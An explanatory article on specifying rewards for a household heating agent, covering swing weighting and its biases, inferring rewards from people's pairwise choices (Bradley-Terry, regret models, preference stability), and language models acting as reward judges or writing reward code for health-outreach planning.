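Most hand-written rewards are sums of several terms, and the people who write them seldom explain how they chose the weights. Knox reproduces published rewards for self-driving cars, including one from 2019 that gives −10 for a collision and +0.5 for overtaking another vehicle. Leaving aside its other two terms, twenty overtakings offset one collision, a rate that probably nobody chose on purpose.

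Decision analysts, who help people choose between options when their objectives conflict, have worked on this problem since the 1970s. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes their standard procedure. The guide is meant for choices such as where to build a training centre, but a household can use the same steps to tell its agent what to aim for.

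The analyst begins by listing objectives, and keeps asking why each one matters until the answer is something the resident wants for its own sake. In this way "charge the battery at night" becomes "a low bill". Suppose her list ends up as comfort, a low bill, and few purchases from the national grid because she worries about pollution. Each objective then needs a measure and a range, running from the worst level that could realistically occur to the best:

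- **Comfort:** evening hours below 19°C in a month, from 40 down to 0
- **Bill:** euros per month, from 140 down to 90
- **Grid purchases:** kilowatt-hours per month, from 300 down to 100

The engineers can supply the ranges, because they know what the equipment can do. The guide keeps the two roles apart in the same way: experts on the subject report how each option performs, and only the people whose decision it is give preferences. (It also keeps cost out of the weighting, since public spending has its own rules. A learning system accepts only one number, so here the bill has to go in.)

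Next come the weights. Asking "how important is comfort to you?" doesn't work, because the answer depends on how much comfort is at stake. *Swing weighting* puts the range into the question. The analyst describes a month in which everything is at its worst, with 40 cold hours, a bill of €140 and 300 kilowatt-hours from the grid, and asks which single item the resident would most like to move to its best level. She picks comfort, and that swing gets 100 points. She then scores the other swings against it. Cutting the bill from €140 to €90 is worth 60 to her, and cutting grid purchases from 300 to 100 is worth 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a month with h cold hours, a bill of b euros and g kilowatt-hours from the grid has the value

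V = 0.5 × (40 − h)/40 + 0.3 × (140 − b)/50 + 0.2 × (300 − g)/200

The penalty is therefore 0.0125 for each cold hour, 0.006 for each euro and 0.001 for each kilowatt-hour. In euros, which she can check more easily, avoiding a cold hour is worth €2.08 to her, and buying one less kilowatt-hour from the national grid is worth about 17 cents on top of its price. Buying from the grid also raises the bill, so if she was thinking of the expense when she gave grid purchases 40 points, the formula counts that expense twice.

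Suppose a new tariff caps the bill at €115. The range shrinks from €50 to €25, and a programmer updates the formula but not the weights, inadvertently making each euro count double. If grid purchases are equal, a warm month (2 cold hours, €110) costs €1.50 more than a cheap one (12 cold hours, €95) for each cold hour avoided.

| Bill range | Weights: comfort, bill, grid | Implied value of avoiding a cold hour | Better month |
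|---|---|---|---|
| €140 to €90 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | €2.08 | Warm |
| €115 to €90, old weights | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | €1.04 | Cheap |
| €115 to €90, bill swing rescored at 30 | 0.59, 0.18, 0.24 | €2.08 | Warm |

The resident is the same in the middle row, but an agent with that reward would leave her cold to save money. Halving the score for the bill's swing, as in the last row, makes the reward match her original preference again.

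The learner needs a reward every hour, and the monthly formula converts easily because it is a sum of straight lines. The reward for each hour is minus 0.0125 if it is a cold evening hour, minus 0.006 for every euro spent and minus 0.001 for every kilowatt-hour bought. The constants can be dropped because a heating system runs for the whole month whatever it does. According to Knox, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if all courses of action last equally long. In a task that the agent can end, the constant would matter, because a small bonus per hour would reward the agent for taking longer. The discount factor also has to stay very close to 1, or the end of the month will count for less than she said.

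The conversion is harder if her comfort doesn't fall in a straight line as cold hours increase. The guide recommends finding the curve by asking for midpoints, such as the number of cold hours that would bring half the improvement of going from 40 to zero. If she says 20, the line is straight. If she says 15, each of the first 15 cold hours in a month lowers her comfort by 3.3 points out of 100, and each later one lowers it by 2. The reward for a cold hour then depends on how many there have already been that month, so the agent has to keep count.

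Another advantage of swing questions is that they concern whole months, so the resident has already judged totals by the time anybody writes a reward per hour. The practitioners in the food-and-water task instead assigned rewards to single moments without considering the totals. Nobody has tested whether swing questions would have helped them, but the questions do address the mistake that most of them made.

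### How stated weights go wrong

Swing weighting only partly corrects a known weakness, which is that people adjust their weights too little when an objective's range changes. In theory, if the range halves, the points a person gives that swing should also halve. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested this in two experiments. People who rated importance directly hardly reacted to the range. Those who scored swings or made trade-offs between two objectives reacted, but too little. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment: 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. In other experiments that Monat collected, the averages were closer to a third.

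These shortfalls can change a decision. In Monat's example, a buyer gives 70% of the weight to price and 10% each to fuel economy, performance and style, then compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins by 7 points to 3, even though the most expensive costs only $200 more and is better in every other respect. Fully adjusting the weights for the narrow price range makes the most expensive car win by 8.2 to 1.8. But with the partial adjustment that Fischer measured for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins in Monat's figures, by 5.07 to 4.94.

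Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to correct for ranges. He would let the buyer set the ends of each scale from experience, say from a price that deserves no points to one that deserves full marks, and then use ordinary importance ratings. The household should follow his advice to fix a wide range in advance, because the trouble comes from ranges that change with the options being considered. Dropping the swing questions is riskier, because a weight is only right if the person had the formula's range in mind when she gave it, and nobody can check that unless the question mentions the range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that the weights people gave for a range that felt intuitive to them were no better than weights for other ranges.

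People also spread weights too evenly, which Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan call equalising bias in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*. One explanation is that people start from equal shares and don't adjust them enough, so the layout of the questionnaire would affect the answer. If comfort, bill and grid purchases appear side by side, each starts at a third. If the analyst groups bill and grid purchases under "resources", comfort starts at a half and the others at a quarter each. Jacobi and Hobbs built a model on this idea in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. It estimates how strongly a person is drawn to equal shares and corrects the weights accordingly.

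A related problem is *splitting bias*, in which an objective may gain weight when the analyst presents it in more detail. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied it with local residents in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* offers the plausible explanation that people's numbers mostly reflect the order of their preferences and only partly the strength. Suppose the designer divides comfort into warm evenings and warm nights. A resident who thinks mainly in terms of order might score the four swings 100, 80, 60 and 40. Comfort now has 180 of the 280 points, or 64% of the weight, up from 50%. The bill has dropped from 30% to 21%, although she never said that money matters less. An electricity company that wanted to promote cheap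 heating could exploit this by listing comfort once and money under three headings.

Trade-off questions avoid some of this but introduce another bias. The analyst describes two months and changes one until the resident can't choose between them. With the weights above, she should be indifferent between a month at €90 with 24 cold hours and one at €140 with none. Fischer found that these questions produced a higher weight for the most important objective than the other methods did. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested 336 people on a choice of apartments and found that the weights depend on which objective the analyst uses as the common yardstick in every question. Using the most important objective as the yardstick in some questions and the least important in others reduced the bias.

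Nobody can say in general which method is right, because a person's true weights can't be observed directly and compared with the results. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, compared five methods and notes that they yield different weights even though they rest on the same theory. The practical response is to use two methods and investigate any differences. If the resident's swing scores make a cold hour worth €2.08 but her trade-offs make it worth €5, the analyst should show her both figures and ask which she stands by.

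Sometimes the difference won't matter. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a 2024 supplement to the British government's handbook on appraising public spending, recommends changing the weights to see whether the best option stays the same. In the household's case, the score for the bill's swing is 60, and the warm month beats the cheap one unless that score rises above 83, so a bias that moved it to 70 wouldn't change the result.

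Averaging over many residents does not cure the bias and can even imitate it. If one person weights comfort at 0.8 and cost at 0.2, and another does the reverse, their average gives the two exactly equal weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, therefore warn against inferring individual bias from group averages. The evidence is also rather old, since most of the research on such biases that Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) reviewed in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* dated from 15 to 30 years earlier. This research concerns people who choose once, between cars, flats or policies. A learning system applies the same weights thousands of times and searches for whatever they reward, so an error that a car buyer would notice at the dealer's could persist for a whole winter.

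### When the terms should not be added

Some terms should not be added together in a reward, however well their weights are chosen, because a sum always lets one thing make up for another. It is reasonable to trade euros against chilly evenings, but no saving on the bill should make up for a power cut in the building with medical equipment. A larger penalty for the power cut only increases the saving needed to outweigh it. The Government Analysis Function's guide suggests setting an absolute minimum that rules out options before anybody weighs them. The equivalent in a reward function is a limit on what the agent may do at all.

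Adding up scores can also fail when people want two things together. Rani and colleagues argue that any correct goal can be turned into a correct reward by giving each fact in the goal a positive score and, when the agent ends the task, rewarding it for the facts that are true. This works with one fact, and discounting encourages the agent to finish quickly, but it can fail with two. Suppose the robot should deliver the suitcase and return to its dock, each fact is worth 1 point, and γ is 0.9. Once it has delivered the suitcase, it can stop and get 1 point. If the dock is seven steps away, going there first is worth 2 × 0.9⁷, or 0.96, so the robot stops where it is. The designer has to reward the combination instead of its parts.

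The most common case, though a less obvious one, is that the trade-off between two objectives depends on a third. Adding weighted terms is valid only if the rate at which a person would trade any two objectives stays the same whatever happens to the others, a condition that decision analysts call *mutual preferential independence*. When it fails, residents will say "it depends". Asked how much she would pay for an extra warm hour, the resident with the elderly father may well say that it depends on whether he is visiting. The guide warns analysts not to dismiss such answers. Pressing her for a single number would produce an average that is too low for the evenings when he is there and too high for the rest.

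The usual repair is to change the objectives, here by counting cold hours during his visits separately from other cold hours. This makes the sum valid again, but splitting comfort in two tends to inflate its weight. The analyst can limit this inflation by scoring comfort as a whole first and then dividing its weight between the two kinds of hour. With a handful of such conditions, the questionnaire becomes long and the swings become hard to imagine, so it may be easier to show her two complete evenings and ask which she prefers.

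## Inferring a reward from people's choices, and checking that the choices are stable

People can say which of two evenings they would prefer without doing any arithmetic. The resident sees a warm evening that cost €6 beside one that had two cold hours and cost €4, and she picks one. After enough picks, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain her choices. A reward function fitted to people's judgements, rather than written by hand, is called a *reward model*. Companies train chat assistants in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, an algorithm fits a reward model to their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

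### From choices to numbers

Getting from picks to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The most common one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a reward r, and the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The model predicts that she picks A 50% of the time if the two options have equal rewards, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. It therefore predicts that people choose consistently when the rewards are far apart and less consistently when they are close. To infer the difference d from the fraction p of choices in which she picks A, the algorithm uses d = ln(p / (1 − p)), so if she picks A 73% of the time, it infers a difference of 1.

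The reward also has to cover evenings she has never seen, so the algorithm estimates a weight for each feature (a measurable aspect such as cost). Suppose that over a winter she compares many pairs in which one evening has two fewer cold hours. When the warmer evening costs €2 more, she picks it 8 times in 10. When it costs €5 more, she picks it 4 times in 10. These shares correspond to differences of 1.39 and −0.41, which gives two equations:

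2c − 2m = 1.39
2c − 5m = −0.41

Here c is the weight of a cold hour avoided and m is the weight of a euro. The solution is m = 0.60 and c = 1.29, so avoiding a cold hour is worth €2.16 to her, close to the €2.08 that her swing weights implied. With more kinds of question, no set of weights will match every share exactly, so the algorithm searches for the weights that make her full set of answers most probable.

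The method needs some inconsistency in her answers to close calls, because those answers determine the weights and her price limit. If she always picked the warmer evening at €2 and never at €5, her limit could be anywhere in between, and increasing the weights would always improve the fit to her answers.

An algorithm can use this to choose its next question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information an answer gives about d is proportional to p(1 − p), so a question she is equally likely to answer either way gives about 25 times as much information as one she would answer the same way 99% of the time. After the answers above, the algorithm should ask about a warmer evening that costs roughly €4 more.

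This saves questions but makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose two warm hours are really worth €6 to her, and a simple algorithm searches between €0 and €8 by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. At €4 she misreads the screen and picks the cheap evening. The algorithm now searches only below €4, and it ends up just under €4 however carefully she answers afterwards. A Bradley-Terry fit can correct the error, but only if the algorithm later asks about higher prices. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) likewise concludes that the value of choosing questions this way depends on the assumed model and on how much people's answers vary.

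Designers can also ask for rankings. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of asking 360 people for opinions on text summaries and image colours, and recommends lists over single ratings or pairs. Ranking four evenings yields six comparisons, although one misunderstanding can spoil all six.

### What wrong answers do to the reward

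Suppose a person truly prefers A 90% of the time, but 15% of answers get flipped at random because she is tired or taps the wrong button. The recorded share is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%, and the inferred difference falls from 2.20 to 1.27. The damage isn't the same for every preference:

| True share choosing A | True difference | Recorded share | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
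| 90% | 2.20 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84% | 1.68 |

Flipped answers shrink large differences in reward proportionally more than small ones. This can change which behaviour is best, whereas multiplying all rewards by the same positive number would not. The largest difference in the table is really 11 times the smallest, but it looks only 6 times as large. With 15% of answers flipped, no share can rise above 85% and no inferred difference above 1.73, even if one of the options is a power cut in the building with medical equipment.

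Random errors distort estimates of everyday trade-offs much less. When she is equally likely to choose either option, random flips leave the odds at 50%, so the estimated price at which she is indifferent hardly changes. In the example above, randomly flipping 15% of her choices would change the estimated value of a cold hour from €2.16 to €2.14. Systematic errors are worse. If she tends to pick whatever is on the left, and the cheap evening is usually on the left, the algorithm will overestimate how much she cares about money.

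### What people judge when they compare

The formula requires a reward for each option but leaves open what that reward measures. When the options are clips of a system at work, most researchers have assumed that people add up the rewards earned during the clip, a total known as the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best that was possible. For a single step with a predictable result,

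regret = V(s) − (r + γV(s′))

where r is the reward for the step, s and s′ are the states before and after it, and V is the highest total obtainable from a state.

The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the first version of the household battery, buying electricity earns −2, waiting earns 0 and γ is 0.9. The resident compares two one-hour clips that start with the battery empty, one in which the house buys electricity and one in which it waits. Waiting has the higher partial return by 2 points, so if she judges the clips by partial return, she picks buying only 12% of the time. But the best total from an empty battery is 13.2, and an hour's delay reduces it to 11.8. Waiting therefore has a regret of 1.3 and buying has none, so if she judges by regret, she picks buying 79% of the time. An algorithm that wrongly assumed partial return would infer from those picks that buying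 electricity earns her a higher reward than waiting. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake.

Knox and colleagues tested both assumptions with a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Delivering its load earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a small amount. Participants learned these amounts and practised driving, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Partial return assigned a typical probability of about 54% to the answers people chose, and regret assigned about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing (the first two figures are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores). Regret explains the choices better, but both leave a lot of people's behaviour unexplained.

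The choice of assumption mattered most when there were few answers. With about 180 or more, rewards fitted under either assumption always produced near-best driving. With 90 or fewer, rewards fitted under the regret assumption did so more often. Forty answers from a single resident would be well within that lower range.

When people choose between equally long clips based on partial return, their choices cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. The constant raises both partial returns by the same amount, so it changes nobody's choice, but it can change the best behaviour in a task that the agent can end.

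But people can only choose by regret if they recognise good decisions when they see them. The resident can tell whether an evening was warm, but she may have no idea whether buying electricity at three in the afternoon was a good decision. The simplest solution is to show her complete evenings that begin and end with the same battery charge. The values of the start and end states then cancel out, so both assumptions predict the same choice.

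### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to reduce the mismatch by making people's answers fit the assumed model. They used the van game again and taught everyone its rewards. Some participants then saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, while others learned how to calculate one of these measures. For another group, only the question changed. Instead of the comparison group's "Which path do you prefer?", they read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

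| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then asking about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Most of the interventions also led to better learned rewards. The exception was teaching people to calculate partial return and then asking them about the same game. Their answers matched the model better, but the reward fitted to those answers did worse than the one fitted to the comparison group's answers. A close fit between answers and model therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to a random place, a question designed to encourage one way of judging significantly pushed people towards a different one.

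These interventions certainly change people's answers, and they may also change their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are altering only how people express a reward, not the reward itself. That is believable in their experiment, where the reward was a list of dollar amounts that participants had just learned. A resident has no such list. If the electricity company trained her to score evenings by cost and cold hours, she might stop considering whether her father was visiting. Her answers would become more consistent and fit the formula better, but they would leave out what she cares about most. The experiment could not test for this because participants were not judging by their own values.

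Rewording a question to make its meaning clear seems fair, but teaching people which considerations count takes the decision away from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it is better to ask more than one kind of question and keep the answers separate. Asking both kinds is useful in their lottery example, because judging outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, and judging decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

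### Whether people give the same answer twice

All of this assumes that the resident would choose the same way next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar assumption by asking participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The larger of its two studies recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. It described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

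On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people repeated their usual choice more than 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice 12–14% of the time, and individuals ranged from perfect consistency to an even split. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the inconsistency, because the software asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

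These results fit the Bradley-Terry model better than they may seem to. The model predicts inconsistent answers when two options have similar rewards, and if a person picks the same patient 86% of the time, it assigns a reward difference of 1.8 between the two patients. Random slips would also have made answers to the easy pairs inconsistent, but those answers hardly varied. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people were least consistent when the weights estimated from their own answers gave the two patients similar scores. This finding is partly circular, because the inconsistent answers were also used to estimate the weights.

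The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Models from two sessions by the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers don't fully determine a model. Even for a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule, agreement between sessions was only 89%. Agreement was lower for real people, so some of them probably weighed the features differently from one day to the next.

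Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with many more people and eight features. Of 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. This study estimated each pair's difficulty from people's answers to other pairs, which removes the circularity, and people still changed their answers more often on harder pairs.

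It also found that people's choices drifted, with models from two sessions agreeing less the further apart the sessions were. Random wavering can't produce that pattern, because it would be just as strong after one day as after ten. Some participants appeared to simplify their rule over time, using fewer features. This might reflect considered judgement or boredom. A designer can't tell which from the choices alone, and has to ask people whether they changed their minds before deciding which of their answers to use.

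Answers about chat assistants are no more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of two responses after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 cases. When they had first rated one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. The researchers decided to test their models only on strong preferences. That is reasonable for checking whether a model can identify a clearly better response, but a household reward depends on slight preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people differed from one another in stable ways, but weights estimated from a person's short history of choices were poorly reproducible. A resident's 40 answers may show that she cares more about warmth than her neighbours do without showing how much more.

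Removing unreliable people from the data can also change whose values count. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the most inconsistent raters from two existing sets of ratings. The majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They measured inconsistency on similar prompts, not identical ones, so some of it may reflect real differences between the prompts.

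### Two reasons for unreliable answers

Some people waver because they have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. They also cite a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher number when they valued each separately. The staff member in the Pittsburgh food study who stressed poverty when writing rules and travel time when comparing pairs may have done something similar.

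A constructed preference still carries some information, because the considerations that come to mind usually matter to the person. Asking forty more questions of the same kind would mostly measure how that kind of question affects the resident's answers. It would be more useful to give her something to base a preference on, such as a trial week with each setting, a clear account of the bills, and time to talk it over. The designer can then ask again in different words. If her answers still vary, they support only a range of weights, rather than precise values.

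Other people know exactly what they are doing but can't explain it. Such *tacit knowledge* is common among experts. For example, a grid engineer might compare pairs of evenings with the same cost and peak demand, and always reject the one where demand jumps within a few minutes. If the formula contains only cost and peak demand, it gives both evenings the same score, and her choices appear random. A trial week or a discussion of her values would help little. The designer should show her the full demand curve, look for pairs where the fitted model predicts her choice badly, ask her what differed between them, and add the missing feature.

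Repeating a question helps to distinguish stable preferences from constructed ones. If shown the same two demand curves a week later, the engineer will make the same choice, but the resident with a constructed preference may not, especially if the wording has changed.

Interviews with 20 members of the American public provide some indirect evidence that people's choices contain more than they can state. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), participants explained their kidney allocation decisions aloud. Many said that weighing up features best described their method, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Half used thresholds or similar rules that a weighted sum can't represent. One participant considered whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is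 terrible for one child or for two. For others, dependents mattered only if they were young. Four people changed their minds while explaining themselves, including one who had dismissed working hours as irrelevant and then used them as a sign of quality of life. The participants were lay people, so the interviews can't show how well inferring a reward from choices captures experts' tacit knowledge.

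### Checks and a rule for stopping

A designer can add several checks to the household questionnaire with little effort. Suppose each resident compares 40 pairs of evenings, then compares 15 of those pairs again a week later. Ten of the repeated pairs should be easy choices and five should be close ones, because changing an answer means something different in each case.

The software should swap left and right at random, both the first time it shows a pair and on the repeats. About 96% of people who ignore position will pick the left-hand evening between 14 and 26 times out of 40, so a count of 30 suggests that position is affecting the answers. The designer can also reverse the order of the features, in case people mostly read the top line.

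A few pairs should contain a *dominated option*, one that is worse in every respect, such as an evening that is both colder and more expensive. Boerstler and colleagues did something similar by including patients who would lose years of life from a transplant, and they discarded any session in which a participant chose one. With residents, the designer should ask about the choice before discarding any answers. Someone who picks the colder, more expensive evening may not be paying attention, or may sleep badly in a warm room, in which case the formula wrongly treats warmer as better.

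Asking people for their reasons can reveal misunderstandings that repeating a question can't. A resident who takes "comfortable" to mean quiet may answer consistently and still mislead the algorithm. However, people can also invent reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers asked people to choose between faces and then secretly swapped the chosen one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. The designer should therefore treat a reason as a suggestion and test it with a new pair. If a resident says she chose an evening because her father was there, the next question can offer two evenings that differ only in whether he is there. The designer should also record the choice before asking for the reason, because explaining a choice can change it. Later methods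 make people's arguments part of the reward itself.

The designer then needs a rule for when to stop and reconsider. A workable one is to set aside the fitted weights if a resident reverses her answers on two or more of the ten easy pairs. A resident who gives her usual answer 99% of the time would trigger this rule by chance in fewer than 2% of cases. One who taps at random would trigger it 99% of the time, and one with clear preferences but 15% of answers flipped would trigger it about three times in four. These figures come from arithmetic, not from a trial with residents. Reversals on the close pairs are a reason to reconsider only if they all go in one direction, which would suggest that the resident has changed her mind.

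If the easy pairs hold, the designer can stop asking once more answers wouldn't change what the system does. In the earlier example, the warm month beats the cheap one if avoiding a cold hour is worth more than €1.50 to her. With ten answers at each of the two prices, the estimate of €2.16 would be so uncertain that her true value could even be zero. If 40 answers at each price split in the same proportions, the plausible range would be about €1.74 to €2.82. That is all above €1.50, so she wouldn't need to answer more questions. If the range still included €1.50 and she kept wavering at that price, more questions wouldn't help much either, because she would be close to indifferent. The designer could then show her both months and let her decide.

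How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the answers will control. Boerstler and colleagues think one session can be enough when the preferences are clear or when 80–90% stability is acceptable, but not when the decision is serious and the questions are hard. A resident who can override her heating with a switch loses little if the algorithm learned from answers she gave on an unusual day. A rule that decides which building loses power first needs to be based on answers from several days.

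## Turning what people say in plain language into a reward

Residents are more likely to say something like "nobody should go cold to save money" than to describe their wishes as swing weights or as forty choices between evenings. A programmer used to have to translate such a sentence into a formula, but a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, can now do much of this work. It can judge the system's behaviour against the sentence, write reward code from it, or interview the resident first and build a reward model from the conversation.

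### One sentence, two rewards

The sentence is underspecified because it leaves open who is doing the saving. The resident may mean that the agents must never keep a flat colder than its occupant wants in order to cut costs. Or she may mean that no flat should be cold for financial reasons, even if the occupant turned the heating down herself. These readings lead to two different rewards for each flat each evening:

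- **Respect the thermostat:** −10 if the flat is colder than its occupant asked for, and −1 for every euro spent.
- **Guarantee warmth:** −10 if the flat is below 19°C, whatever its occupant asked for, and −1 for every euro spent.

Suppose that extra heating would cost €2 in each of these flats:

| Thermostat setting | Temperature without extra heating | Respect the thermostat | Guarantee warmth |
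|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 17°C | Heat | Heat |
| 16°C, because the occupant fears the bill | 16°C | Don't heat | Heat |
| 22°C | 20°C | Heat | Don't heat |

The rules agree about the flat in the top row, so a designer who checked only flats like that would never notice the difference. A follow-up question can show which rule the resident means: "Your neighbour has turned her heating down to 16°C because she is afraid of the bill. Should the system leave her flat at 16°C or warm it to 19°C?" A resident who would leave it at 16°C means the thermostat rule, while one who would warm it means the guarantee, and the designer then has to ask who pays.

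Both rules also contain numbers the resident never gave. The 19°C is a guess at what "cold" means. The −10 lets an agent leave a flat cold whenever heating it costs more than €10. She seems to rule out that trade, so a fixed limit would suit her better than a penalty. A language model given only her sentence must also fill in these details.

### A language model as judge

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the judging method in *Reward Design with Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's wish and a written account of what the agent had just done, then asked whether this behaviour fitted the wish. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0, from which the agent learned.

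In one test, an agent had to accept or refuse proposed splits of a sum of money, for example by refusing any offer below 30%. GPT-3 gave the right reward 91% of the time, compared with 67% for a conventional classifier trained on the same examples. In another test, an agent negotiated over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as stubborn or competitive. With three explained examples, GPT-3 was right 90% of the time and the classifier 50%, and the classifier needed hundreds more examples to catch up. When the researchers gave GPT-3 only one example of a proposed split, leaving out the reason for the verdict lowered its accuracy by an average of 32%.

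The researchers wrote most of these wishes themselves so that they could score the results. They also ran a pilot with ten people, who each chose a negotiating style, picked three sample negotiations and explained whether each one fitted the style. The participants rated the agent trained on their answers 3.7 out of 5 for fit, and an agent trained on the reversed answers 1.6. Their examples clearly steered the agent, but this is a weak test because the other agent was trained to do the opposite of what they wanted.

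A judge can also be fairly accurate and still teach the agent little. For the style called "versatile", the classifier was about as accurate as GPT-3, but only because "no" was the right answer for about 70% of negotiations and the classifier answered "no" for 96%. A reward that is almost always 0 gives an agent little information about which behaviour to repeat, and the agent trained with the classifier did much worse than the one trained with GPT-3.

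With a judge, the resident can inspect her own description and the verdict on any evening. If a verdict is wrong, she can add that evening to the examples and give her reason. But there is no written rule for her to read, so if the model accepts the neighbour's cold flat on Monday and rejects a similar one on Thursday, she can't look up why. Judging also requires many verdicts. One per building per hour for the 26 simulated buildings comes to about 228,000 for each simulated year, and an agent may need many simulated years of practice.

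GPT-3 is long out of date, and a current model would probably do better at these games. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) still lists this method, in which a language model stands in for the reward function, as a line of research, alongside methods in which the model writes the reward function. Later researchers have mainly added an interview to change how people supply the examples, or had the model write code once so that it doesn't have to be called repeatedly.

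### Reward code from a planner's instructions

The main attempts to turn planners' stated priorities into reward code concern ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its health workers can call only a small share of these women, so software chooses whom to call. The software uses a *restless bandit*, a model in which each woman is either engaged with the messages or not, and can switch between the two whether or not anyone calls her. The standard reward counts every engaged woman equally, but a planner may want to favour one group, such as older mothers.

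Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, gave Google's Gemini Pro an instruction of this kind, a list of the recorded features, and notes on how to write the code. The model wrote two candidate rewards. A program trained a calling policy on each and simulated the results. Gemini then read how engagement was spread across ages, incomes and education levels, and picked the candidate that best fitted the instruction. That candidate went into the prompt for another round.

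The researchers tested 16 instructions, pairing each with their own reward, which Gemini never saw. They scored policies on a scale where calling women at random gets 0 and a policy trained on the researchers' reward gets 1. Gemini's rewards averaged 0.87 at the first attempt and 0.93 after picking and revising. The standard reward, which ignores the planner's instructions, still averaged 0.57, more than half of the 0.93.

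In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) extended the method to requests that name two groups, such as low-income and older mothers. They generated prompts from a template and simulated 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. The women's records were real, but the researchers generated the effects of calls artificially because past calls were too rare to measure them reliably. In *PRIORITY2REWARD*, Verma, Nguyen and colleagues then built a screen where a health worker can type a priority and see the proposed reward functions.

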